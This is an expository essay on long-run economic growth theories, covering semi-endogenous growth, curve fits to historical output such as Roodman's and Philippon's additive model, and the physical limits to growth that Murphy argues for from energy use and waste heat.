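Suppose λ is 1 and φ is −2, values that Jones considers roughly consistent with American data. Each 1 percent improvement in technology then makes the next one about 3 percent harder. If the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year, technology grows by 1 percent a year. Economists call this growth semi-endogenous because it comes from research that people choose to do, but its long-run rate depends on *n*, which policy can do little to change.

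A government can still raise the level of technology. If it doubles the share of people in research in this example, growth jumps from 1 to 2 percent, then falls halfway back in about 14 years. Technology ends up 26 percent higher than it would have been. If φ were 0.8 and growth again started at 1 percent, falling halfway back would take about 200 years, and technology would end up 32 times as high as it would have been. A voter or finance minister would then have little reason to care that the effect on growth was temporary.

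The number of researchers can grow faster than the population only while the share of people in research is rising, and that share cannot exceed 100 percent. Jones roughly estimates that research in the United States has grown 3 percent a year since the 1950s, with 1 percentage point coming from a larger workforce and 2 from the rising share. If the share stopped rising, growth from new ideas would eventually fall from 1 percent a year to a third of a percent. If the workforce also stopped growing, growth would fade as in the last row of the table above.

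Making researchers more skilled could in principle substitute for adding more of them. In 1988 Robert Lucas published a model in which people's skills grow exponentially from one generation to the next. This works only if children whose parents have twice as much skill learn twice as much in each hour of study, and Jones finds essentially no evidence for that. A few more years of education produce only a one-time improvement in researchers' skills.

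Jones's theory also needs something to grow exponentially, so a critic could ask whether it just moves the assumption from ideas to population. Jones replies that exponential growth is natural for population in a way that it is not for knowledge, because people, like bacteria, reproduce in proportion to their number. Some bacteria double every twenty minutes, and with enough nutrients a colony would match the mass of the Earth in two days. But no colony has ever had enough nutrients to do this, which shows the weakness of the reply. If the human population grew by 1 percent a year for a thousand years, it would rise from 8 billion to about 170 trillion. So over such a period, semi-endogenous theory is an argument against constant percentage growth, unless something other than people can do the research.

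### Theories that keep growth without more people

Alwyn Young (1998), in *Growth without Scale Effects*, complained that Jones had solved the puzzle "only by purging all long-run growth from the model". Young's alternative drew on Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who wrote about ship design and invention in the 1930s. Gilfillan noticed that inventors often solve the same problem in many ways. A 1901 book showed twenty ways to guide a piston rod, and another listed eighteen radically different methods of contraception.

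A larger market may attract a wider variety of products, each needing its own researchers. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, ten to each. If the population, the researchers and the products all double, every product still has ten researchers and improves as fast as before. People have more choice, which raises their standard of living, but growth does not accelerate. This could explain why a fivefold increase in researchers left growth unchanged.

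Pietro Peretto and Howitt developed related theories. Jones explains that in this family of models, a constant population can sustain exponential growth, and a government can raise the growth rate by moving a larger share of people into research, which puts more researchers on each product. In Young's own model, however, a proportional subsidy for innovation attracts more firms with more products but does not change the long-run growth rate.

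Jones objected that these theories need two exact conditions instead of one. The value of φ must equal one within each product line, and the number of products must rise in exact proportion to the population. If the number of products rises more slowly, each product gets more researchers and growth accelerates, as in Romer's model. If it rises faster, research on each product dwindles until the only growth left depends on population growth.

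The second condition matters less over short periods. If products multiplied by 1.2 percent a year and researchers by 1 percent, the number of researchers per product would take about 350 years to halve. The condition on φ is more open to challenge, as Jones cites later studies of individual products, from computer chips to corn, in which each percentage improvement took more and more research. Economists who have compared the theories using national data on research and productivity disagree about which fits better.

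### Whether ideas can run out

Martin Weitzman took a different approach in *Recombinant Growth* (1998), based on the idea that new ideas often combine old ones. The number of possible combinations rises much faster than the number of ideas. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs, 100 make 4,950 and 1,000 make 499,500. A laboratory testing 1,000 pairs a year would need about 500 years to test all 499,500, and each success would add about 1,000 more.

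Weitzman concluded that the long-run limit on growth is people's capacity to turn ideas into working ones, rather than a shortage of possible ideas. In his model, the economy eventually grows at a constant rate that depends on how much people save and invest in developing ideas.

This is a good answer to the fear that inventors will run out of things to try, but the things they try may become less valuable. Samuel Kortum modelled research in 1997 as a series of random draws, in which only a draw better than the best so far counts as progress. If the quality of new techniques followed a bell curve, the best of a thousand draws would typically be 3.2 standard deviations above average and the best of a million only 4.9. If outstanding techniques are more common than a bell curve implies, a thousand times as many draws might give a best technique ten times as good. The equation for ideas produces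 the same pattern when λ is 1 and φ is −2, because technology is then proportional to the cube root of all the research ever done.

For Weitzman's economy to keep growing at a constant rate, a fixed share of income must go on buying the same percentage improvement. Counting combinations cannot establish that. The theories of the 1990s thus reach different conclusions about an economy with a constant population because they start from different assumptions:

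| Theory | Growth with a constant population | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Romer; Aghion and Howitt | Constant percentage rate forever | φ is exactly one |
| Jones | Continues forever, but the percentage rate falls towards zero | φ is below one and technology has no ceiling |
| Young; Peretto; Howitt | Constant percentage rate forever | φ is exactly one for each product, and the number of products is proportional to population |
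| Weitzman | Constant percentage rate forever | Developing an idea does not become more expensive |

All of these theories except Jones's assume a process of discovery that sustains endless constant growth, and Jones's relies on an endlessly growing number of researchers. None of them derives such growth from the fact that people can share ideas. Even the slow growth in Jones's theory depends on the equation for ideas still holding at levels of technology that nobody has observed.

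### The Nobel prize and the missing energy

In October 2025, Aghion and Howitt shared half of the Nobel prize in economics, and Mokyr received the other half. In its announcement, *They show how new technology can drive sustained growth* (2025), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences honoured all three "for having explained innovation-driven economic growth". Romer had won the prize in 2018. The 2025 award was for explaining two centuries of growth, and John Hassler, chair of the prize committee, warned that further growth could not "be taken for granted". The Academy stressed the political danger that firms and interest groups threatened by new products would block them.

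The economist Wim Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond! Anthropocentric Stories of Innovation and Growth*, sees a physical danger instead. He argues that the laureates' theory ignores energy or treats it as just another input, although fossil fuels powered the growth that the theory sets out to explain. He also argues that economists who expect innovation to make growth sustainable assume that clean energy can easily replace fossil fuels and that better quality can easily replace larger quantities of material. Against this, he points out that the world has kept burning more fossil fuel while adding renewable energy.

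The basic models do leave out energy. In Romer's model, output comes from skills, labour, machines and designs, and the machines need no fuel. Economists can add a natural resource, as Solow and others did in 1974, but if the elasticity of substitution between that resource and other inputs is below one, growth then depends mainly on inventions that save the resource.

The best reply is that researchers can choose what to invent, and that prices and policy influence their choice. Daron Acemoglu, Aghion and two colleagues modelled this in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). In their model, researchers improve either clean or dirty technology, whichever is more profitable. Because dirty technology starts ahead, researchers keep improving it unless policy intervenes. A carbon tax and subsidies for clean research can redirect them, and if the two kinds of energy are close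 enough substitutes, clean technology eventually overtakes dirty technology and no longer needs support. If the two are complements, the model implies that avoiding an environmental disaster requires giving up long-run growth. The theory therefore does not assume easy substitution in every case, but its conclusion about growth depends on how easy substitution is.

Naudé also wrongly cites a 2019 model of automated research by Aghion and colleagues as an example of easy substitution. The tasks in that model are hard to substitute for one another because its parameter ρ is negative. Naudé's own formula for the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ), so a ρ of −1, for example, gives an elasticity of 0.5.

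The growth of fossil fuel use also does not show how far clean energy could replace it. Energy demand was rising, and most governments taxed carbon lightly or not at all, so people had little reason to give up fossil fuels. Britain has stopped burning coal for electricity, but power stations are among the easier places to replace a fuel. Naudé notes that petroleum holds around a hundred times as much energy per kilogram as a lithium battery, which matters a great deal for heavy transport. A tax can make it profitable to look for an alternative in such cases, but the theory of innovation cannot predict whether researchers will find one.

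## Fitting curves to the growth record, 1960 to 2026

The growth theories of the 1990s differ in their long-run predictions because they make different assumptions about research. Other writers have set the causes of growth aside, fitted a curve to past growth and extended it into the future.

### One episode, several curves

Critics of this method object first that there is too little data to fit. Fast growth has lasted for about 200 of the roughly 12,000 years since people began to farm, and it has happened only once. The records of the rich countries are not separate trials, because those countries adopted one another's inventions. Nobody can tell from a single episode how long such episodes usually last. An economist in seventeenth-century Amsterdam could also have fitted a rising line to Dutch incomes, but their growth later stalled.

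*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2022) compares 130 years of US GDP per person with an exponential curve, as textbooks do, and with a quadratic one. Both follow the data closely, but the quadratic fits slightly better. The exponential curve misses the latest figure by about $8,000, or 13 percent, an error that is hard to see on a logarithmic scale.

Curves that agree about the past can part company soon afterwards. The three in this table start from the same output, 1, and the same growth rate, 2 percent a year:

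| Years from now | Additive | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.24 |
| 20 | 1.40 | 1.49 | 1.57 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 7.2 | infinite since year 91 |

One recession could hide the differences after ten years. After a century, the forecast depends almost entirely on which curve the forecaster chose.

The objection to extrapolation applies to pessimists as well, because anyone who expects growth to fade is also extending a pattern or relying on a theory. Extrapolation has sometimes worked for decades. For example, a trend line for US output per person drawn in 1929 would have stayed accurate until 1987. The objection is therefore much stronger against forecasts that span centuries than against those that span decades.

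### Growth that speeds up with size

In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, as Shendruk (2026) explains in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. The population had grown faster as it got larger, and on their curve it became infinite on the date in their paper's title.

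A simple equation produces this result:

growth rate = *s* × *y*^B

Here *y* is the size of the population or economy, *s* is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth speeds up with size. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is one, doubling the size doubles the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 32 years, the next take 16, 8, 4 and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into 64 years. The same thing happens for any B above zero, though more gradually when B is below one. The time left until *y* becomes infinite is 1 divided by (B × the current growth rate), so the hyperbolic column in the table above, with a B of 0.55, reaches infinity in year 91.

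Von Foerster's B was about one. World population was doubling roughly every 30 years in 1960, and on his curve the doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and to six months by late 2025. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, reports that the historian Alan MacEachern told Newsweek the formula stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. But population growth had already peaked in 1968, at 2.1 percent a year. On the predicted date, November 13, 2026, the world had a little over 8 billion people, and many governments were worrying about low birth rates.

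The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, adds that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to intervene. The population biologist Joel Cohen told Newsweek that von Foerster had left out the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children. The curve had fitted two thousand years of estimates and then given good forecasts for three decades, but no one could have told from either success that people would make that choice.

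Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offered an explanation for the acceleration. A larger population has more inventors, and everyone can use what they invent. In a Malthusian economy, better technology then allows the population to grow, which adds more inventors. Kremer's model predicts that the population growth rate is proportional to population, so that B is one. He also tested the model on societies that had no contact with one another, a test that doesn't rely on the shape of the world curve. Those that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. But there were only a few such societies, and they differed in more than size.

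The prediction also depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Combining the Malthusian production function with the equation for new ideas from the 1990s gives

B = λ − θ(1 − φ)

where θ is the weight on land. If λ and φ are both one, B is one, as Kremer predicts. If φ is −2, the value that Charles Jones considers roughly consistent with American data, and θ is 0.54, as in England before steam power, then B is about −0.6. Population growth would have slowed as the population rose. The same feedback between people and ideas can therefore produce a runaway acceleration or a gradual slowdown.

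### From population to world output

Estimates of world output show a similar acceleration, which the essay *Hyperbolic growth* sets out as a list of doubling times, based on figures by the economist Brad DeLong:

| Doubling completed in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fits two million years of world output with three modes of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Each mode grew about a hundred times faster than the previous one. If another such change came, an economy that now doubles in 15 years would double in about eight weeks. Hanson says the pattern "weakly suggests" that this could happen within a century. The estimate relies on only two past transitions,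 and a combination of four exponentials fits the data just as well.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, returned to a single accelerating process but treated its randomness more carefully. Earlier curves described a smooth path with errors around it, whereas in Roodman's model a plague or war that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth. He fitted the model to world output from 10,000 BC, which he put at $1.6 billion (4 million people at Maddison's $400 each), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion, and estimated B at about 0.55. In simulations that start from the 2019 economy, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* reports that the model gives a 50 percent chance that world output will be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043.

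Roodman checked the model by refitting it to the data before each date and seeing where the next figure fell in the predicted distribution. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile. All four figures since 1990 were low. Independent errors would not cluster like this, so the model underestimates the acceleration that came with industrialization and overestimates recent growth. With B at 0.55, output on a path to infinity in 2047 would have been growing about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. Output had actually doubled over the previous 19 years, growing about 3.7 percent a year.

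The date at which a fitted curve reaches infinity also depends on the period used to calculate it. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth from the year 0 to 500 implied a date between 1700 and 2000. Growth from 500 to 1000 implied about 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 implied the late twentieth century.

Roodman takes the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model stops being accurate before that point, and that a process whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable. When he added to the model a natural resource that the economy depletes, the same acceleration ended in collapse.

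### The evidence before 1700

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel examined the data behind these curves and found "very little empirical support" for hyperbolic growth before the Industrial Revolution. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Other series offer little independent confirmation. Maddison's figures for the years before 1500 draw heavily on a 1978 population atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, which Kremer also used (What We Owe the Future, *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, 2023).

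Garfinkel also fitted the growth equation to population data up to 1700. The confidence interval for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero, so the data are compatible with exponential growth at a constant rate. He thinks a one-off transition in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend.

In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that it is hard to believe population grew at a constant rate before 1700. If it grew fivefold from the year 0 to 1700 and had always grown at that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the previous 10,000 years. With about 200 million people alive in the year 0, only about 15,000 could have been alive in 10,000 BC, far below the usual estimate of 4 million. But he conceded that the result depends heavily on how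 much population grew after the year 0, which is uncertain. If it only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth over the earlier period, which is plausible.

Roodman argued in the same discussion that any curve, even one shaped like the Manhattan skyline, fits history if everything it misses can be counted as error. A model can fail only if it also specifies how the errors should behave, for example that one period's error doesn't help predict the next. His own model partly failed by that standard, and he accepts that growth may have accelerated in bursts.

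Growth clearly accelerated at some point, but the early data are too poor to show whether it did so smoothly. An extrapolation to the 2040s requires smooth acceleration.

### How constant-rate forecasts have done

The exponential model has had better data and a mixed record. Its success between 1929 and 1987 was with GDP per person, which combines technology with capital, education and hours of work. Forecasts of productivity have done worse. The US president's Council of Economic Advisers projected in 1970 that output per hour would grow by 2.8 percent a year, and in 1971 that it would grow by 3 percent, with no end date. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) includes both projections in its collection of forecasts. Its first author is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve, not Charles Jones. Output per hour grew by an average of 2.5 percent a year from 1948 to 2013,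 and more slowly than that for most of the period after 1973.

A forecaster can keep the model in line with the data by revising the growth rate whenever it changes. Philippon objects that a model whose rate keeps falling can fit almost any curve. Economists who use a constant rate as a long-run benchmark need the actual rate to stay roughly constant.

### The additive alternative

Philippon proposed that TFP instead rises by a constant amount each year. He imagines two forecasters in 1983 who know American TFP since 1947. To predict TFP from 1984 to 2019, one fits a constant percentage rate and the other a constant yearly gain. The percentage forecast ends far too high, while the additive one stays close to the actual figures. With TFP set to 1 in 1947, the yearly gain is 0.0245 in the data of Antonin Bergeaud, Gilbert Cette and Rémy Lecat. In John Fernald's series for American business,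 it is 0.0276 if improvements in education count as part of TFP.

Over 75 years, TFP that starts at 1 reaches 2.9 if it gains 0.025 a year and 6.4 if it grows by 2.5 percent a year. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the exponential model, because nobody in 1983 would have used a rate of 2.5 percent. By then, after 36 years of gaining 0.025 a year, TFP would have been 1.9, and its average growth rate would have been about 1.8 percent. Extending that rate to 2019 gives 3.6, which is still almost 30 percent too high compared with the additive rule's 2.8.

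Additive TFP does not make income additive, because people invest part of what they gain. With a weight on capital of 0.3 and capital growing in line with output, the additive rule implies:

| Years after 1947 | TFP | TFP growth rate | Output per hour | Yearly gain in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.5% | 1.0 | 0.036 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 1.3% | 2.7 | 0.048 |
| 75 | 2.9 | 0.9% | 4.5 | 0.056 |
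| 150 | 4.8 | 0.5% | 9.3 | 0.070 |
| 300 | 8.5 | 0.3% | 21 | 0.089 |

Living standards would rise without limit, and by more each year, even as the percentage growth rate fell towards zero. A falling growth rate since the 1940s would then be normal rather than a slowdown that needs explaining.

Jones and colleagues tested the additive and exponential models on US data from 1890 to 2022, leaving out the war years 1942 to 1946. They let the yearly gain in the additive model and the growth rate in the exponential model drift over time. They used each model to forecast probabilities for TFP ten years ahead, then gave more weight to the model that had assigned a higher probability to what happened. They started with odds of nine to one in favour of exponential growth. Until about 1970 the weights hardly changed, because early growth was too slow to separate the curves and an upward break in the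 1930s made the comparison harder. After that, the weight on the additive model rose to nearly 100 percent.

That figure exaggerates how much evidence there is. Ten-year forecasts made in 1980 and 1981 overlap by nine years, so half a century of results contains only about five separate decades. Jones and colleagues recognise that such tests can give a false sense of precision, so they make the weights respond less to each result. A score difference that would normally shift the odds by a factor of 20 shifts them by a factor of about two.

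They also ran the comparison for 23 countries from 1950 to 2022. In the median country, the additive model's typical ten-year forecast error was 44 percent smaller than the exponential model's. They name Ireland, where multinational companies distort GDP, as the exception, but in their table of forecast errors the exponential model has the smaller error only in Greece.

Most of these countries were catching up with the United States for part of the period, and such countries usually slow down as the gap closes, whatever technology is doing at the frontier. Nor did the yearly gains stay constant everywhere. Measured in units of American TFP in 1947, Philippon's figures are:

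| | Yearly gain, 1947–1990 | Yearly gain, 1991–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| Sweden | 0.022 | 0.028 |
| Denmark | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Japan | 0.029 | 0.012 |
| Euro area | 0.037 | 0.016 |

The additive rule describes the first three well. In Japan and the euro area, the gain fell by more than half, so even an additive forecast made in 1990 would have been far too high.

### Errors, breaks and units

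The most specific criticism concerns how the models treat random yearly swings in TFP. *Report likelihood ratios*, an essay written in response to Philippon in 2022, compares how probable the American TFP data since 1954 are under the additive and exponential models. It first finds a ratio of about 50 to 1 in favour of additive growth. But the standard exponential model assumes that yearly swings stay the same size in percentage terms, while the additive model implies that they shrink as TFP rises. American swings did shrink, for reasons that may have nothing to do with the trend. Once both models allow for this, the ratio falls to 1.56 to 1, so someone who initially thought the two models equally likely would end up only 61 percent confident in the additive one.

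Two tests in Jones and colleagues' study address the essay's criticism. When they let the size of the errors change over time in both models, the weight on the additive model still approaches 100 percent. They also compare only the central forecasts, ignoring the probabilities, and the additive model's average squared error at ten years is less than half the exponential model's (0.068 against 0.158). The criticism removes much of the apparent certainty in the year-to-year data, but it does not explain why the exponential model tends to forecast too much growth over a decade.

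Over longer periods the additive model needs breaks. Philippon finds that American TFP, set at 1 in 1890, rose by 0.017 a year until about 1933 and by 0.057 a year afterwards, a change he links to the spread of electricity. By a rough calculation, an additive forecast of TFP made in 1929, before the break, would have put output per person in 1987 at least a fifth below the exponential line that proved nearly right in the earlier test. Jones and colleagues find that Solow's data for 1909 to 1949 barely favour one model over the other.

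For Britain, Philippon estimates TFP from GDP per person and finds further breaks around 1650 and 1830. When the 2022 essay gave an exponential model the same number of breaks, the British data favoured it over the additive model by more than 3,000 to 1. The essay warns against taking that ratio literally, because the data are poor and its fitting procedure may have missed better versions of either model. The result is still a reason to doubt that additive growth describes several centuries as well as it describes the United States since the Second World War. In a newer 2026 version of their paper, Jones and colleagues describe American TFP growth more cautiously, as "conditionally additive".

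In Philippon's own long-run model, TFP rises by a constant amount each year until a major technology arrives, which has a 0.5 to 1 percent chance of happening in any given year. This break resets the yearly gain in proportion to the level TFP has reached. After the 1930s break, the yearly gain was 3.3 percent of TFP's level at that time. If breaks keep coming at a steady rate and stay as large in proportion, growth is additive within each era but roughly exponential across many eras. The evidence for additive growth therefore supports a gradual decline in the growth rate only until another comparable technology arrives.

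Whether technology follows a straight line also depends on how it is measured. It can be modelled as improving all inputs together, which is what TFP measures, or as multiplying the amount of work each worker can do. If one measure follows a straight line, the other curves. Philippon finds that two descriptions fit seventy years of American data equally well. In the first, TFP including education follows a straight line, and the yearly gains in living standards keep growing. In the second, the technology that multiplies educated labour follows a straight line, and the yearly gains level off at a constant amount once education stops improving.

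### How wide an honest forecast is

Philippon also compares what the models imply for 2060. He holds population constant and uses the previous forty years to measure the uncertainty:

| Model | GDP in 2060 relative to 2020 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2.0 | 1.6 to 2.6 |
| Additive | 1.59 | 1.42 to 1.76 |

The exponential range is as wide as American GDP in 2020, and Philippon questions whether such a forecast is useful. But the additive model's narrower range is better only if it is accurate. Both ranges depend on the chosen model being correct, and the additive one also depends on no new era beginning. Philippon's estimate of how often major technologies arrive implies an 18 to 33 percent chance of at least one by 2060.

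Statisticians who try to allow for such changes get wider ranges. Lunsford and West's 50-year tests were already a reason for caution, and century-long forecasts from the international growth model by Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson are very uncertain. Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) compared a statistical method of this kind with a survey of experts. Their central estimate for growth in world GDP per person from 2010 to 2100 was 2.1 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Growth at the central rate would make people about 6.5 times as rich in 2100 as in 2010. Growth one standard deviation lower or higher would make them 2.4 or 17 times as rich, and there is roughly a one-in-three chance that the outcome will fall outside that range.

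### What the curves leave out

Fitting curves can rule out some forecasts. Population did not follow von Foerster's curve after the 1990s, and American TFP has not kept growing at its early post-war percentage rate. Over a decade or two, the additive model has predicted TFP better than the exponential one. But a curve cannot show when the conditions behind it will change, and each large forecasting failure in this record came from such a change.

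A causal theory can explain why different curves fit different periods. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) argues that one theory accounts for both the acceleration of world output over 10,000 years and the steady growth of the leading economies over the last 150. Growth could speed up when higher output led to more people, and more people to more ideas. Once richer people began to have fewer children, higher output no longer led to more people. Growth could then stay steady while the number of researchers rose, but there was no longer a reason for it to accelerate.

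The same reasoning changes what the additive trend implies. Jones and colleagues infer that φ is close to zero, meaning that past discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones. In the equation for new ideas, a φ of zero gives a constant yearly gain only if the amount of research is also constant. Charles Jones estimates that American research has grown by about 3 percent a year since the 1950s. Additive TFP grew by an average of 1.4 percent. At those rates, if λ is one, the yearly gain stays constant only when φ is about −2. Each discovery would then make the next one harder, and growth in research would have kept the yearly gain constant. If research stopped growing, TFP would fall below the additive trend as well.

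## The argument from physical limits, 2009 to 2022

A curve fitted to past growth doesn't account for physical limits, so a forecaster can extend it beyond what the Earth could support. Several writers have therefore assumed a modest growth rate and asked when continued growth at that rate would exhaust the sunlight, overheat the planet or use up the atoms in the galaxy.

Tom Murphy, the physicist behind a well-known dialogue based on his dinner with an economist, gives the fullest version of the argument in *Limits to economic growth* (2022). He argues that energy use on Earth must stop growing within a few centuries, and that the economy can't grow for long after that.

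### Energy and waste heat

People use energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts, or 18 trillion watts. Murphy assumes this rate grows by 2.3 percent a year, close to the growth of the past century, so it increases tenfold every hundred years. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 173,000 terawatts, so energy use would overtake it in roughly 400 years. It would overtake the Sun's entire output after 1,300 years and the output of all 100 billion stars in the galaxy after 2,400 years, far less time than the 100,000 years light takes to cross the galaxy.

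A new source such as nuclear fusion would not remove the problem, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth can get rid of that heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. Murphy finds the temperature at which the heat coming in equals the heat going out:

F(1 − α)πR² + P = 4πR²σT⁴

F is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), α is the share of it the Earth reflects (0.293), R is the Earth's radius, P is human energy use, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and T is the temperature in kelvin. The Earth receives sunlight over an area of πR², its disc as seen from the Sun, but radiates heat from its whole surface, 4πR². Without human energy use, T is 255 kelvin, or −18°C. Murphy adds 33 degrees for the greenhouse effect, which gives the actual average of about 15°C.

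With energy use starting at 18 terawatts, his formula gives:

| Years from now | Energy use (terawatts) | Warming from waste heat (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 180 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 1,800 | 0.9 |
| 300 | 18,000 | 9 |
| 400 | 180,000 | 65 |

At this growth rate, Earth's average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water after about 420 years. Murphy uses this result to show that the growth rate cannot last, not to predict future temperatures.

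Waste heat would endanger people long before it boiled the oceans. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, consider two earlier thresholds. Rapid warming of about 6 degrees might cause ecosystems to collapse worldwide, and warming of about 42 degrees could cause the planet to start losing its water. By their formula, if energy use grew 2.3 percent a year from today's level, it would cross these thresholds after about 280 and 370 years. At 1 percent, it would take about 640 and 850 years.

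These dates depend heavily on the growth rate and very little on anything else. At Murphy's rate, cutting waste heat to a tenth would delay them by a century, and doubling the world's energy use overnight would bring them forward by only 30 years. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) argues that energy demand from AI will hasten the boiling point, which it calls the "Kelvin limit". But a one-time jump in demand would hardly matter unless growth also stayed faster afterwards. Balbi and Lingam report that the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko wrote in 1969 that waste heat from human activity would rival sunlight in under two hundred years. That required energy use to grow about 5 percent a year. It has since grown more slowly, which roughly doubles the time.

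Solar power is a partial exception, because sunlight warms the Earth whether or not people use it first. Solar panels add heat only to the extent that they absorb light the ground would have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's calculation, this is at most about 30 percent of the heat from the same amount of fusion or fossil energy. But solar power on Earth can't exceed the sunlight that arrives, and energy use growing at Murphy's rate would reach that limit in 400 years. Engineers could also offset waste heat by shading the planet. Even if they blocked all the sunlight, energy use could rise only about 6,800-fold before the Earth became warmer than it is now, which would take about 380 years at 2.3 percent a year.

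This part of the argument is sound, and Noah Smith, one of Murphy's harshest critics, accepts it. But it has almost no bearing on the next century, when even ten times today's energy use would warm the planet by only a tenth of a degree. Today's waste heat is about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added. Murphy expects energy use to peak within decades because he thinks fossil fuels will run short. That claim depends on geology and engineering, and the heat balance is not evidence for it.

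*Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) assumes that GDP and energy use stay linked as they have been, and finds that GDP growth of 2 percent a year would bring total warming to 7°C within a few centuries at best, even with fusion power. If energy use instead leveled off at 100 times today's level, which would warm the Earth by about one degree, sustaining that growth for a thousand years would require the energy used per unit of GDP to fall by a factor of about 4 million.

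### Whether necessities can become almost free

Murphy thinks a fall of that kind is impossible. He supposes that physical production stops growing when it makes up half of the economy, and that activities such as counselling and art dealing keep total GDP growing tenfold every century. Physical goods would then make up 5 percent of the economy after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. People would spend almost none of their income on food, energy and materials. Murphy calls this ludicrous for essential goods whose supply cannot grow, since one person could buy the entire supply and raise the price.

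He concludes that physical goods must keep some minimum share of spending, and that growth ends once they fall to that share. If the minimum is 25 percent, GDP can at most double after physical production stops growing, which takes 30 years at the growth rate he assumes. In the dialogue on Do the Math, energy starts at about 10 percent of GDP and the economist agrees to a minimum of 1 percent, which would allow a century of growth.

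The conclusion does not follow, because a good can keep its share of spending while the economy grows. Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth of all products, weighted by spending. If the supply of energy is fixed and energy keeps a 10 percent share, while everything else grows by 2.3 percent a year, real GDP grows by about 2.1 percent. Energy becomes more expensive relative to other goods, and people spend a constant share of their rising income on it. This growth is real, because people have more of everything except energy, although the physicist in the dialogue dismisses it as inflation.

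Robin Hanson makes this point with a formula in his reply, *Murphy on Growth Limits*:

U = E^a × N^(1−a)

U is how well off people are, E is energy and N is everything else. In a competitive market, energy's share of income stays at *a* however large N becomes. As N grows, U rises without limit even if E never changes.

Hanson's formula has an elasticity of substitution of one. The table compares it with a higher and a lower elasticity. In all three cases, energy use is fixed and all other inputs grow tenfold each century. Energy starts at 10 percent of spending, and output starts at 1.

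| Years | Energy's share, elasticity 2 | Output | Energy's share, elasticity 1 | Output | Energy's share, elasticity 0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 100 | 3% | 8.7 | 10% | 7.9 | 53% | 5.3 |
| 200 | 1% | 83 | 10% | 63 | 92% | 9.2 |
| 300 | 0.4% | 820 | 10% | 500 | 99% | 9.9 |

Necessities become almost free only if the elasticity is above one, so that people can easily do without more energy. Murphy has good reason to doubt that. But growth also continues forever if the elasticity is exactly one, and energy then never becomes a negligible expense. Growth stops only if the elasticity is below one, which Murphy in effect assumes when he describes demand for critical resources as inelastic. Energy's share of spending then rises until energy takes up almost all income, as an essential resource does in the models of 1974. So his conclusion can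 be right, but the warning sign would be a rise in energy's share of spending, not a fall.

Even with an elasticity below one, growth may continue for a long time. If energy starts at 10 percent of spending, output can rise at most tenfold when the elasticity is 0.5, but 10,000-fold when it is 0.8. Energy-saving technology raises these ceilings, though Murphy points out that many devices have little room left to improve. Electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. If every device could become at most ten times as efficient, the ceiling would rise at most tenfold. The elasticity for a whole economy also depends on what people choose to buy, and nobody has observed what they choose in an economy whose output has grown a thousandfold on a fixed supply of energy.

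Murphy's point about buying the entire supply is weak in any case. Noah Smith replied that air is essential, fixed in quantity and free, yet nobody corners the market in it, because anyone who tried would drive up the price. His example shows that a necessity can be cheap, but not that energy would be. Air is free because there is more of it than anyone wants, whereas people would want more energy than a fixed supply could provide.

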